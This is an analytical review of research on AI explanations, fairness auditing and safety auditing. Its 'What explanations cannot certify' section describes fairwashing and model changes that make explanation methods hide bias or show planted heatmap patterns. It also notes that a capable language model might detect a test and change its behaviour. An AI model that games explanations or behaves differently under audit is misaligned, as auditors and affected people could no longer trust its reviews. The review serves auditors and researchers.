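*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people recognise bias that works through another feature. Its 350 participants predicted whether borrowers would repay on time, with advice from a model. The loans were real, but the researchers invented a gender and a university for each borrower and made the model favour men. Some participants saw each borrower's gender, while others saw the university instead, which for some borrowers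 was a women's college. Some participants in each group also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had counted towards the model's prediction.

Each participant judged ten borrowers at a time. The model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. The difference was one person, so nobody could have inferred a bias from the predictions alone.

The charts that showed gender helped people notice unfairness, but those that showed the university didn't. In both cases, people who saw charts accepted fewer women than people who didn't, so their decisions were less fair. Goyal and colleagues suggest the charts may have helped people rationalize the model's predictions instead of questioning them. Participants' accuracy rose, partly because the researchers had linked gender to repayment in the data, so following the bias often gave the right answer.

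The researchers then told all participants that the model was biased, and told some participants in the university version which colleges mainly women attended. Without charts, learning both facts made people more aware of the unfairness but did not make their decisions significantly fairer. With charts, disclosure improved both awareness and decisions in the university version. In the gender version, people with charts accepted more women after the disclosure, but the gap in acceptance rates did not narrow significantly.

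Explanations were thus most useful to people who already knew what to look for, as in the dog-classifier experiment. Goyal and colleagues tested only whether people overrode individual predictions, and nobody corrected the model.

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it reveals unfairness. Deck and colleagues quote a study by Shulner-Tal and colleagues in which people tended to consider a favourable decision fair with almost any style of explanation. They also quote a finding that perceived fairness fell when explanations helped people understand that a distribution was biased, so a lower fairness rating can mean that the explanation worked.

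The style of explanation also affects how people judge fairness. Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Dodge and colleagues in which showing people the outcomes of similar cases helped them notice inconsistent treatment. Describing the influence of each feature made people more confident that they understood the model, and they rated it as fairer. A company that chose the explanation that led customers to rate its model as fairest might choose one that hides inconsistent treatment.

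People who notice unfairness don't always correct it well either. In a study by Schoeffer and colleagues, which Goyal and colleagues also describe, people who considered a model less fair overrode it more often, even when this made the decisions less fair.

### What explanations cannot certify

A company can also mislead reviewers on purpose. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced LaundryML, a program for finding readable rules that closely imitate a model but look fairer. Suppose a bank's model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, so the ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.67. A set of rules that approves the same people plus 50 more women agrees with the model on 95 per cent of applicants and has a ratio of 0.83. The bank could present these rules as an explanation of its model while still rejecting the 50 women. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), by the same team,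 measures how closely such rules can imitate an unfair model as they look fairer.

A company could instead alter the model so that an honest explanation method gives a misleading result. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a loan model that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a feature for tax, which is always 40 per cent of income, and then adds this term to the score:

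1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax)

The term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. An explanation based on the weights would make gender look as if it hardly matters.

The same problem affects heatmaps used in safety work. Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers whose heatmaps showed the number 42 whatever the picture contained. The training changed the classifiers' accuracy by only about 0.2 per cent.

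Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanation methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness", meaning fairness in how the model reaches its decisions. They cite Anders and colleagues for a proof that no method in a certain broad class can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. Later in their survey, they describe the same result as showing that most methods can reliably do this, which is presumably a slip.

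The original proof is narrower than either description. It covers three heatmap methods that use the model's internal calculations, and it assumes that real data occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. It shows that models with the same outputs on real data can have very different explanations, but it isn't about fairness. Anders and colleagues also propose correcting explanations by removing the part that concerns combinations of features no real case has. In the loan example, this removes the effect of the added term, and gender again counts most. In their tests, the corrected explanations were considerably harder to manipulate, but not impossible.

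In their proof sketch, Popoola and Sheppard imagine a model that behaves fairly on the auditor's queries and unfairly on real applicants. Such a model can evade detection by methods such as LIME, which query it with artificial inputs. But if the auditor submits real applications, the model can't give the same application both a fair and an unfair answer. The survey also defines a model as fair if people who match in every relevant respect get similar explanations whatever their group. By that definition, two models that give each person the same explanation are equally fair, so the proof needs another standard for calling one of them unfair.

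The survey's citation of Begley and colleagues is also doubtful. It credits them with documenting that minorities get poorer explanations, but their paper's stated contributions are methods for dividing up a gap and for correcting it. Deck and colleagues attribute the argument about poorer explanations to Balagopalan and colleagues and to Dai and colleagues.

The papers on manipulation therefore support a more limited conclusion, that a reassuring explanation does not prove a model fair. Auditors can sometimes detect such manipulation. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) describes a test for inconsistencies between a company's answers and imperfect outside data. In an experiment on income data, the test detected one type of manipulation 80 per cent of the time but did less well on others.

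Safety auditors face the same limit, since a heatmap or chain of thought that shows no fault does not prove a system safe. They can also be misled by a system that behaves differently under audit. A loan model does this only if someone builds it to, whereas a capable language model might detect a test and change its behaviour without being designed to.

### What each practice could borrow

Safety auditors could choose a measure and a threshold before correcting anything, as fairness researchers do. They could also make more use of appeals. Deck and colleagues list six requirements for a fair procedure, including that people can get a wrong decision corrected. Appeals would help auditors find rare failures as well, because each complaint points to a case that a random sample would probably miss.

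*Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (Ghai, 2023) describes D-BIAS, a fairness tool that may also be useful for safety. It draws a diagram of which features in a dataset influence which others. A reviewer can delete or weaken a link, such as one from gender to getting a job, and the program generates a new dataset that reflects the change. For the pneumonia data, such a diagram could separate the effect of asthma from that of intensive care, but the hospital would need records of each patient's treatment to draw it.

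Fairness reviewers could start searching for failures instead of waiting for them to appear in a sample. They might look for pairs of similar applicants whom the model treats differently, and test corrections on applicants whose data wasn't used to make them. Popoola and Sheppard recommend repeating a fairness audit on data from a later period and asking people from the affected groups whether they can identify the main reason for a decision.

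Safety and fairness reviewers should both test corrections in combination. Ghai compared nine automated ways of making a model fairer and 50 combinations of them, and found that adding another correction sometimes made a fairness measure worse.

### Corrections that help one aim and harm the other

A fairness correction can make a system less safe. Suppose a hospital model checks 1,000 older patients, of whom 100 have a dangerous infection, and 1,000 younger patients, of whom 50 have it. A perfect model raises 100 alarms for the older patients and 50 for the younger. If a reviewer equalizes the rates at 75 alarms per group, the hospital misses 25 infected older patients and treats 25 healthy younger ones. Requiring the model to detect the same share of infections in each group would avoid this.

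Removing information about groups can also weaken protection. Deck and colleagues point out that the language of hate speech varies with its target. A detector that can't take account of the target may learn mainly the language people use against the largest group and miss abuse of smaller ones.

Safety corrections can make a system less fair. Suppose a diagnostic model refers patients to a specialist when its confidence is low. Its confidence will probably be low more often for patients from groups with few examples in the training data. If it refers 5 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, it may make fewer dangerous errors in both, but the second group will wait longer for a diagnosis. An auditor who counted only wrong diagnoses would record the drop in errors and miss the longer wait.

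Sometimes one correction makes a system both safer and fairer. Popoola and Sheppard describe a commercial health-care algorithm that used patients' past costs to decide who needed extra care. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them too little help. Predicting patients' needs instead of their costs would treat the groups more equally and direct care to sick people the algorithm had missed.
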